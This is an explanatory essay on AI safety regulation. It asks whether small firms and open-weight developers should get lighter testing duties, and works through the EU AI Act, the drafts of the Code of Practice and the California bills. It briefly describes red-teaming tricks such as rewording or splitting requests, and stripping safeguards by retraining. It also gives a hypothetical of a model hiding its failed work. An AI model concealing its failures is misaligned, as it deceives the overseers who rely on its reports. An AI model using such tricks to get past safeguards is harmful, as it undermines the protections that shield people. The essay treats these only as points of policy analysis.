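# Should small firms and open-source developers face lighter AI safety duties?

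## What are the duties, and what would make them proportionate?

Laws and codes on advanced AI increasingly require developers to test their most capable models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing takes skilled people, computing time and money. Many of these rules set lighter duties for small firms, and some drafts do the same for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Supporters of these concessions want to keep the market open to newcomers and protect free software. Critics object that a firm's size does not determine what its model can do.

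Suppose a laboratory of 40 people and a company of 5,000 finish equally capable models. The laboratory posts its model online as a downloadable file. The company keeps its model on its own servers and charges customers for access. How much testing should each have to do? Both sides of the dispute appeal to proportionality, but they mean different things by it. Those meanings are easier to sort out once we know what the testing involves.

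### The testing duties

Model evaluation is the broadest of the terms and covers any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluation continues throughout a model's life, including after release. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. For example, testers might give a model 200 programs with known security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. Others can repeat the test and compare the result with that of last year's model.

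A benchmark tests only what its designers thought to test, and its score can understate a model's ability. A model that fails on one short prompt may succeed once testers give it software tools, extra attempts or more computing time. Testers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and match it to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A cheap evaluation without elicitation can be worse than none, because a low score can give false reassurance.

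Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find out what harm it can do and how its safeguards fail. If the model refuses a request, a red-teamer will reword it, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or pose as a doctor. Even if a model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests on a benchmark, a red-teamer may find a trick that gets all 100 through. Red-teaming can't guarantee that a model is safe, because a week of failed attacks shows only that those particular people didn't break it in that week.

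Exploratory research is open-ended investigation of a model for capabilities or behaviour that nobody has yet defined a test for, whereas benchmarks and red-teaming start with some harm in mind. The final version of the European Code calls it "open-ended testing". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the purpose of this testing in the sample framework *Safety Security Framework diff* (2025) as "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". For example, researchers might let a model run a simulated office for several days, read through everything it did, and notice that it hides its failed work. Nobody could write a test for that habit until someone had noticed it. This duty is the hardest to write into a rule, because nobody can say beforehand how much of it is enough. It is also the easiest to drop, because a report without it has no obvious gap.

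In an external evaluation, a qualified tester independent of the developer examines the model, and may run benchmarks, red-team or explore. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes an arrangement at a large developer in which outside organisations chose their own methods, and the company's experts then reviewed the model's outputs and rated how severe the harms were. An outside tester does not share the developer's blind spots or its interest in the launch date, and may know things the developer's staff do not, for instance about pathogens. But developers often give outside evaluators a restricted version of the model, little information and little time, so the evaluators can miss a danger that the developer's own staff would have found.

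### Weights, interfaces and training compute

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The alternative in the opening case is an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers and get answers.

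The company with the API can watch for abuse, block a customer, add a filter or shut the model down. The laboratory can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded, and a user with modest skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. But outsiders can study the laboratory's model directly, adapt it, and run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone.

An "open-source" model is an open-weight model that has a free licence and meets any further conditions a given law sets. The EU's AI Act exempts qualifying open-source models from certain transparency duties. The exemption does not cover the most capable class, "models with systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The heavier testing duties apply to these models.

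The Act picks out that class mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text.

By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion units of text takes about 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act starts to presume systemic risk. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is much harder to define in a statute, but it may also become outdated. In a statement collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the threshold might soon stop matching that aim.

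The calculation does not include headcount or revenue. A laboratory of 40 people can cross the threshold if it rents enough computing power, just as the company of 5,000 can, and the opening case assumes that both have.

### When is a developer small?

European rules use two size classes. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines small mid-caps, the class just above. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, which now refers to both definitions.

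| Class | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise (within the SME class) | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| SME, upper limit | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

To count as small, a firm must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. Young AI firms can hold a great deal of money while selling very little, so a laboratory with 40 staff, €5 million in sales and €2 billion of investors' money in the bank is still a small enterprise in EU law.

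The Commission foresaw that a large group might use a small subsidiary to qualify as small, so its rules count connected firms together. Where one enterprise holds a majority of the votes in another, or otherwise controls it, the two are "linked" and each counts all of the other's staff and finances. A holding of 25% or more without control makes them "partners", and each counts the other's staff and finances in proportion to the stake. If the company of 5,000 buys 30% of the laboratory, the laboratory's headcount becomes 40 + (0.30 × 5,000) = 1,540, which is too large for either class. If it buys 60%, the two are linked and the headcount is 5,040.

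The rules are more lenient for venture capital. A venture fund can hold 25% or more of an SME without becoming its partner, as long as the fund does not control it. The Commission went further for small mid-caps, where even a controlling investment fund does not count as linked if it keeps separate accounts and has a predefined plan to sell its stake. A supplier of computing power that neither owns shares in the laboratory nor controls it also adds nothing to the count. A firm keeps its status until it has exceeded the ceilings for two consecutive accounting periods, which is a long time in a field where a start-up can multiply its staff within a year.

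A separate package of EU laws, Omnibus IV, raises the ceilings for small mid-caps to fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million on the balance sheet, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. Parliament voted on the package in its second plenary session of November 2026, but the Council had yet to formally adopt it. The title of the draft regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) lists the regulations it amends, and the AI Act is not among them, so the limit for AI duties remains 750 staff.

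### The legal test of proportionality

Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law, and a measure must pass three settled steps to satisfy it. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply these steps to the testing of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, though they write in a personal capacity.

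The measure must first be suitable, meaning that it contributes at least minimally to a legitimate aim. Requiring a hacking quiz that every recent model answers perfectly would not be suitable, because the regulator would learn nothing from the result about the model being tested.

A duty must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work equally well. If an automated test yields the same information as a month of testing on the company's servers, the regulator can require only the automated test.

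Finally, the duty must be balanced, meaning its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. If a model cannot exploit a software flaw even when testers point to the faulty line, an expensive trial on hundreds of hidden flaws is hard to justify.

The third step of this test matters most for the dispute over small and open developers, because that is where a regulator can weigh the firm's means. Mougan and colleagues list two considerations for this step. The first is the model's risk profile, meaning how probable and severe the harm is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. The second is the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity, including how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". If the laboratory with €2 billion in the bank spent the money on computing power and hired no testers, its lack of testers would be self-inflicted and so a weak reason for lighter duties.

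Mougan and colleagues treat open-source availability as an early indicator of risk, but they also count the release strategy among the factors that affect how heavy a burden is. The legal test therefore gives regulators some discretion to be stricter or more lenient with a laboratory that releases its models openly.

### Risk and capacity

That third step involves two kinds of proportionality. Proportionality to risk means duties grow with the probability and severity of the harm a model could cause. Proportionality to capacity means they grow with the developer's staff, money and experience. In most of the economy the two lead to similar duties, since a large chemical plant, for example, usually has both more dangerous material and more safety engineers than a small one. In the opening case they lead to different duties.

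If duties should match risk, the laboratory should test at least as much as the company, because its model is equally capable and it has given up the power to correct a mistake after release. Some people think openness reduces the danger, or adds little to what is already available. If they are right, the laboratory's duty shrinks, but not because the laboratory is small. The laboratory should test less if duties should instead match capacity, because ten full-time testers would be a quarter of its staff and a five-hundredth of the company's.

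If the company instead released a small speech-transcription program, too weak to help anyone do serious harm, it could easily afford ten testers, but they would have almost nothing to look for. Ability to pay is therefore no reason to require testing. Inability to pay can at most be a reason to excuse a developer from it, and a developer's lack of money does not protect the people an untested model puts at risk. But a firm given a duty it cannot meet may not do any testing. It may cancel the model, sell itself to a larger rival, or fill in the forms without doing the work. Anyone who thinks duties should depend on risk alone has to say which of these will happen and why it is acceptable.

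A firm's capacity can also affect how it meets a duty without changing what the duty requires. Under the amended AI Act, makers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or medical devices, may scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, but they must keep the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires. The European Parliament and Council justified such measures by citing the administrative burden on smaller firms, and did not claim that smaller firms make safer products. The quality-management provision does not cover the testing of general-purpose models.

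Four positions recur in the debate. The first is to scale duties by risk only, so that equally dangerous models get equally rigorous tests whoever makes them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, comes close to this position in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though he would offer small firms a simpler way to prove compliance. The second is to scale duties by company size as well. ACT, a trade association, urges this in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), arguing that rules built for large companies burden small ones disproportionately. The third is to exempt open releases, since their makers give the work away and anyone can inspect it. An early draft of the European Code went some way towards this by setting the target for exploratory research by open-source-only developers at zero. The fourth is to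 be stricter with open releases, because nobody can recall them. Brundage is sympathetic to this too, and calls it "exactly backwards" to require red-teaming of a model behind an API while excusing the same model as a download.

In politics, people often support the second and third positions together because they picture open developers as small, but neither position implies the other. If the company of 5,000 published its weights and the laboratory sold access through an API, a size exemption would cover the laboratory, while an open-source exemption would cover the company.

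## What did Europe's Code of Practice ask of small and open developers?

The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still fulfil those duties, so the Code can lighten the work only as far as the Act allows.

### What the AI Act exempts

The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market a "provider". Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 53(2), open-source providers are exempt from both documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence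 that lets anyone use, change and pass it on, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

Some well-known downloadable models fail the licence condition. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission denied the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require the largest users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models under that licence are open-weight but not open-source for the purposes of the Act.

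The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The exempted duties require documentation so that outsiders can learn how a model works and what its maker intended it for. A developer that has published the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided most of this information. But finding out whether the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent requires testing. The recitals, the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, therefore say that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider whose model has systemic risk.

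Article 55 sets the heavier duties for these models. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have no exception for small firms or open licences. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold may argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the argument must rest on the model's characteristics, so the laboratory in the opening case could not rely on having 40 staff.

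Article 56(5) governs how signatories of a code report on their commitments. It requires "key performance indicators" and reporting commitments to reflect differences in the participants' size and capacity. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that shows whether a signatory is keeping a promise, such as the share of its tests that another team has reproduced. The provision doesn't cover the tests themselves or mention how a developer releases its models. The Code's drafters therefore had an instruction to ease reporting for small firms, but none to ease the testing of open models.

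### The second draft

Four groups of independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission. Their second draft appeared in December 2024 as Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It set out broad commitments, measures for carrying them out, and proposed indicators for tracking the measures. It listed proportionality to risk and proportionality to the provider's size as separate principles. Under the size principle, small firms would get simplified ways to comply, and the indicators for systemic-risk providers would reflect size and capacity "where appropriate".

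Under Measure 10.7, signatories would commit to "exploratory work, appropriate to the size of their organisation and the risk being assessed", such as exploratory research or open-ended red-teaming. They would also have to look for emerging capabilities, not only known ones. The matching indicator was "internal staff hours spent on exploratory safety research as part of all research hours", with a target of 10% for larger firms and 0% for SMEs and for providers that released only open-source models.

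Three other indicators also had separate targets.

| Indicator in the second draft | Larger firms | SMEs | Open-source developers of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hours spent on exploratory safety research (10.7.1) | 10% | 0% | 0% if they release only open-source models |
| Evaluations that other teams can readily run (10.3.3) | 25% | 0% | No separate target |
| Parties given guidance on good testing practice (10.8.1) | 10 | 0 | No separate target |
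| New testing tools shared with at least five others (10.8.2) | 3 | 0 | 0 if they "substantially" release open-source models |

The concessions on portable evaluations, guidance and tools spare a small firm from helping other developers. If the firm keeps its testing software to itself, other developers lose something useful, but the firm may know its own model just as well as before. The target of zero hours for exploratory research is different because those hours go into finding dangers in the developer's own model. Of the four concessions, only this one could directly leave a danger undiscovered.

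The concession also covered some developers that were not small. The laboratory would have qualified as an SME and, if its licence met the conditions, as an open-source developer too. The company of 5,000 would have qualified if it had switched to releasing only open-source models. But because the draft said "exclusively", a single closed model would have disqualified it for all its models. Only a large firm with at least one model that was not open-source faced the 10% target.

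The target was an indicator, and under Article 56(5) of the Act indicators were supposed to vary with a firm's size. This can explain why the target was zero for small firms, but not why it was zero for a large company that published everything. The drafters' risk principle allowed for differences in "distribution strategies" only where these affected the risk or the tools available for managing it. In their notes on the changes to this part of the draft, the drafters mention cutting bureaucracy for SMEs and choosing methods suited to open releases, but neither is a finding that open models need no exploration.

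### Was the draft "exactly backwards"?

Brundage was responding to this zero when he complained, as quoted earlier, that the draft excused open developers from the red-teaming it required for models offered through an API. He added that even people who think open models are inherently safer, or who worry about crushing small businesses, would struggle to defend an "infinitely lower red teaming burden".

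The rest of the draft does not support so strong a reading. The zero applied only to a target for hours, and the commitment in Measure 10.7 to do exploratory work still applied to every signatory. Measure 10.2 also applied to all of them. It required state-of-the-art evaluations and listed red-teaming as one possible method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. An open developer could have chosen other methods from that list, but it would still have had to evaluate its model, and Article 55 of the Act would still have required adversarial testing.

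The draft also set a much heavier target for elicitation, another kind of testing, with no discount for small firms. A firm with an exploration target of zero could therefore still have faced it. For the gravest risks, signatories were to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest project outside safety. If that project took 20 engineers one year, the elicitation target would be 15 engineer-years. Brundage thought this unworkable even for large companies and asked the drafters to scrap it.

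Small firms might also have needed outside assessors more often. Measure 16.1 called for an external assessment of a risk if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A laboratory without a biologist would be more likely to meet the second condition than a company with a team of them. A provider that searched early and in good faith but found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

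Brundage was therefore wrong to suggest that open developers would have had no red-teaming burden, but he was right about exploratory research. The target for it was zero hours, so a signatory that did none would have met it. If the AI Office had later accused that signatory of breaking Measure 10.7, it could have pointed to the word "appropriate" in the measure and the zero beside it. The wider evaluation duties would not have made up for the missing research, because a developer can run every recognised test and still miss a kind of behaviour that no test covers.

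Someone defending the zero target could reply that hours are a poor measure, because a developer that automated half of its exploratory work would move further from the 10% target while learning just as much. That is a good reason to drop the target for everyone, but it doesn't justify keeping it for large firms with closed models and setting it at zero for the rest.

Brundage blamed legislators. He argued that lobbying had put conflicting demands into the Act, which was supposed to match duties to risk but also treat small businesses and open source as nearly untouchable, and that the AI Office could not resolve the conflict. His argument is fair for small firms' indicators but doubtful for open models with systemic risk, since the Act withdraws their exemption and Article 56(5) does not mention them. The drafters chose the zero for open-source developers and could have dropped it without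 waiting for Parliament.

He also proposed a way to ease the burden on small firms without reducing the testing. External assessors would join a company for a week every few months, as if they were employees, and then tell the EU whether it was complying. They would know the Code well from visiting other firms, so a small developer would not need to master a long document or write all its own reports. Specialists in different risks might have to share the job, because no single assessor could judge them all.

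### Other differences in the second draft

Developers of every size had to test, but several duties varied with size. The second draft encouraged SMEs to run existing evaluations, such as open-source test suites, while larger firms had to try to improve on them. A large firm needed a chief risk officer or equivalent with a well-staffed department, but an SME could give the job to one executive with enough time and support. These rules adjust the duties to the firm's means and sacrifice less than setting the exploration requirement at zero, although a firm that runs only published tests may miss problems they don't cover.

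The draft was in some respects harder for open developers to follow, because they usually cannot see how people use a downloaded model. Signatories that could not get enough information about use in other ways were to require it in their licences and enforce those terms. The target was for 50% of licensees to report useful evidence on the most serious risks. A company with 30 business customers could try to meet that target, but the laboratory might have 100,000 downloads and not know who made most of them.

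A provider that released a model only as open source, and did not build it into any product itself, also had to use its licence to require licensees to evaluate the systems they planned to build. The provider probably could not have checked whether they did, and a licence with this condition might no longer have counted as free.

By contrast, the draft's security safeguards against theft covered only unreleased weights, so they stopped applying once a developer published them. This is sensible, since anyone can download published weights without stealing them, but it has no bearing on how much testing the developer should do before release.

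### The third draft

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, dropped every KPI, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version, according to the text from the European Commission. The change removed the 10% target for larger firms, which outsiders could have used to judge those firms' efforts. It also removed the zero target for SMEs and open-source developers, which had been an explicit concession to them.

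The duty to do exploratory research remained, but without a fixed share of research hours. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the third draft's safety section, has separate parts for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and the use of their findings.

The size principle also became shorter. It still asked for simplified compliance for small firms, but it lost the sentence about reflecting size and capacity in the key performance indicators for systemic-risk providers. Because that sentence concerned only the indicators, its removal may have been tidying up. Some allowance for capacity remained elsewhere, for instance in a commitment to match the resources for managing risk to the organisation's complexity as well as to the danger of its models.

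In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of open models, complained that the draft now used "proportionate" mostly about the risk and not the type of developer, which was an accurate description. The company also doubted the drafters' expectation that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 firms, because it saw ever smaller teams building models with state-of-the-art performance. If it was right about those teams, more small firms would need help with compliance, and more would be making the models the rules were written for.

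Hugging Face objected mainly to the list of risks developers had to assess. The draft named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Hugging Face accepted cyberattacks, because testers could measure that risk against specific scenarios, and thought collaboration would bring the cost within small developers' reach. It called the others an "impossible challenge" for open developers because science had not settled how to show due diligence on them. It also considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that a rich company could still produce results loosely connected to these risks, while small developers depended on shared and well-founded methods.

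That argument is about the state of the science in March 2025, and it would apply to a large company as much as to a small one. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, a test result from a company of 5,000 is worth no more than one from a laboratory of 40, even if only the company can afford to produce it. Hugging Face accordingly suggested moving the disputed risks to the draft's list of optional ones for all developers, not just small ones, at least until the next review.

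Hugging Face welcomed some relief in the draft. It cut duplicated work on models derived from others, and its rules on testing a model as part of a larger system took account of small firms' capacity and gave the AI Office a supporting role. But the company regretted that the drafters now discouraged developers from sharing evaluations and related data, after telling larger firms to share them in the second draft. A small developer that can borrow a good test doesn't have to develop its own, so this change may have hurt small firms more than the loss of a target they were unlikely ever to be judged by.

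Hugging Face's often-quoted remark that SMEs were left in a "precarious legal position" was about copyright, where the second draft had explicit SME exemptions and the third was unclear about them. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* likewise noted that many of the concessions in the copyright section had disappeared. We can learn little about red-teaming from these complaints.

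ACT, the small-business lobby, disliked the change for another reason. It warned that relief could be unpredictable or opaque if it depended on case-by-case dealings with the AI Office, particularly as the office was not yet fully operational. That uncertainty might discourage small firms from using the Code at all. The concern is strong because a six-week negotiation with a regulator is manageable for a large company but could exhaust a start-up's money. In another response, ACT had asked for grants or shared tools. These would make a duty cheaper to perform without reducing it, and they address small firms' limited capacity better than an exemption does.

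Twelve European digital associations called the third draft encouraging but still too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the drafters had weakened the safeguards, though it acknowledged that providers would find it harder to exempt themselves from external assessment. The two complaints can both be right, since a code can require many reports and still set low standards for the work they describe.

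### The final Code

The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) extended the concessions for SMEs to small mid-caps. The concessions covered reporting, governance and support, but the main testing duties were the same for everyone.

| Duty in the final Code | Larger signatories | SMEs and small mid-caps |
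|---|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office on each model | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Oversight of risk at board level | A committee or another suitable independent body | One board member may take the main responsibility |
| Checks on the firm's own risk management | An internal audit function or equivalent | Periodic review by the board |
| Help from the AI Office | No special provision | May ask for support or resources |
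| Open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Required | Required |
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Required, with exceptions | Required, with the same exceptions |

Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, with no exception for firms with few staff or for open-source developers. The laboratory and the company must both do it, but neither has to meet a quota. This is stricter than the second draft for the laboratory and looser for the company, which previously had a quota.

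External evaluation works in a similar way. A signatory can skip it if its model is as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, under a procedure examined in a later section. It can also skip it if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Neither exception mentions size, but small firms may use the second more often, because busy evaluators have good reason to take better-known and better-paying clients first.

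The shorter reports also carry some risk. The model report is the AI Office's main source of information on what a developer tested and how. If it omits how long testers worked or which attacks they tried, the office may be unable to tell a sound evaluation from a superficial one. The condition that cuts be necessary helps only if the office asks questions when a report lacks detail. Still, allowing less reporting is easier to correct than allowing less testing, because the office can request missing details later if the tests were run.

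The final Code has no counterpart for open developers to the zero in the second draft. It does exempt a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can already download. Thieves gain little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. The exemption applies equally to start-ups and large companies, so it is based on risk rather than size, and it covers more models whenever somebody openly releases a better one. The comparison requires some care, because a model can be weaker in general and still better at, say, designing proteins. The developer must still evaluate an exempt model, because the exemption covers only security.

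### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many small firms download a large model and adapt it, for example by training it further on legal documents, rather than train one from scratch. If every such firm became a provider with full duties, the rules would cover thousands of businesses. The drafters had assumed there would be few providers and had asked the Commission to settle whether these firms count as providers. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised guidance on this question.

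The guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at one third of the original training compute:

modifier becomes a provider if modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute.

Suppose the company publishes a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A firm that adapts the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than 10^25 operations to do so. An adaptation that uses 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original compute, is far below that limit. If the firm cannot know how much compute the original took, the limit is instead a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, provided the original model is in the systemic-risk class. Even a firm that exceeds the limit has duties only for its modification.

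This guideline applies regardless of a firm's size, but it protects most small firms more effectively than any concession in the Code because they never become providers. However, compute is a weaker guide to danger here than it is for newly trained models. Retraining a copy to strip out its safeguards takes very little compute, so a firm could do that and publish the result without becoming a provider, while a firm that used a third of the original compute to improve the model's Finnish would become one. The original developer therefore has to anticipate harmful modifications in its own tests before it publishes the weights.

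### Signatories, the omnibus and enforcement

In July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral pledged to sign the Code and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online account of the drafting. Small European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias were also on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, were not on the list. So several of the most important open developers were outside the Code from the start. The Act still applies to them if they put models on the EU market, but they must find their own way to prove that they comply.

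The Act followed the Code in easing duties for small mid-caps a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws (Ferrari, 2026). The proposal gave small mid-caps several reliefs that the Act had reserved for SMEs, such as simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems. It did not propose to lighten Article 55 for anyone. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, includes the flexible quality management described in the previous section. Ferrari's *Digital Omnibus e AI Act* advises Italian banks and insurers that simplification does not suspend compliance, which is also true for developers of general-purpose models.

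The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It promised to assume that signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order changes, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, explains that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

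Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the laboratory with €5 million in sales, 3% would be €150,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or three years' revenue. Article 99 caps fines for SMEs at the lower of two such figures, but it covers other breaches. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and would presumably stay well below the maximum for a firm of 40 people. A withdrawal order is less useful against the laboratory than against the company, because it can stop new official downloads but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

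## Where do American laws and other countries draw the line?

The European rules put their heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, whoever they are, but lighten some of the paperwork for small firms. Under American state laws, the duties also depend on the model, but the developer's revenue then determines whether it owes most of them.

### What a law can measure

A law on advanced AI needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that brings a developer under the law or adds to its duties. Legislators have used five: training compute, training cost, the developer's revenue, its number of users, and how the model is released, for instance as a download or as a service.

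Each trigger has practical weaknesses. Training cost falls as chips improve, so the same model may cost $120 million one year and $80 million two years later. A developer that posts its weights online may not know how many people use them. California's current law, SB 53, requires a state department to review the law's thresholds every year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate compute in advance because they plan their training runs, but outsiders can usually only estimate it. Revenue is easier to check, at least for a company that publishes its accounts.

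| Law | Whom it covers | Who owes more |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed from 10^25 operations |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | No higher tier |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
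| New York, RAISE Act (amended in 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since 2026) | AI businesses serving the Korean market | Developers of advanced systems from 10^26 operations |

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, set two tests for the models it would cover. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but the cost test would have stayed.

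Together, the two tests imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If the average price had fallen to 70 cents, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost $84 million, and the bill would not have covered the model. The model would still have been no less capable than one trained a year earlier at the higher price.

The bill would have placed the same duties on every developer above the line. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down and a written safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance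 every year. The bill's definitions had no revenue test, so the laboratory of 40 people would have had all these duties if it had trained an expensive enough model.

SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, had the compute threshold but no cost condition. The bill's compute threshold was a fixed number, whereas the EU's is a third of the original model's compute. If the original model took 10^27 operations, the EU threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^26, or 11 times the one in SB 1047.

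Supporters of open models objected to how the bill treated developers who lose control of their models once they release them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would punish the original developer for other people's misuse of a model. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if its maker might have to switch it off.

The final text largely resolved the second complaint, because the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. More of the first complaint remained valid. A developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk, and its testing had to consider what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards. Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though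 an open developer had most reason to worry about these cheap modifications. The testing procedure still had to address them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open source. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, and so would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

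West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, had defended the same thresholds by saying they would exempt most smaller start-ups. Newsom's main stated reason for rejecting the bill was therefore the feature Wiener had offered as a protection for small firms. If Newsom's objection was sound, the remedy was to cover more models or to choose them by a better sign of danger, but the law he signed exactly a year later did neither.

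### SB 53

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer could provide all of this without running any safety tests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic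 risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control.

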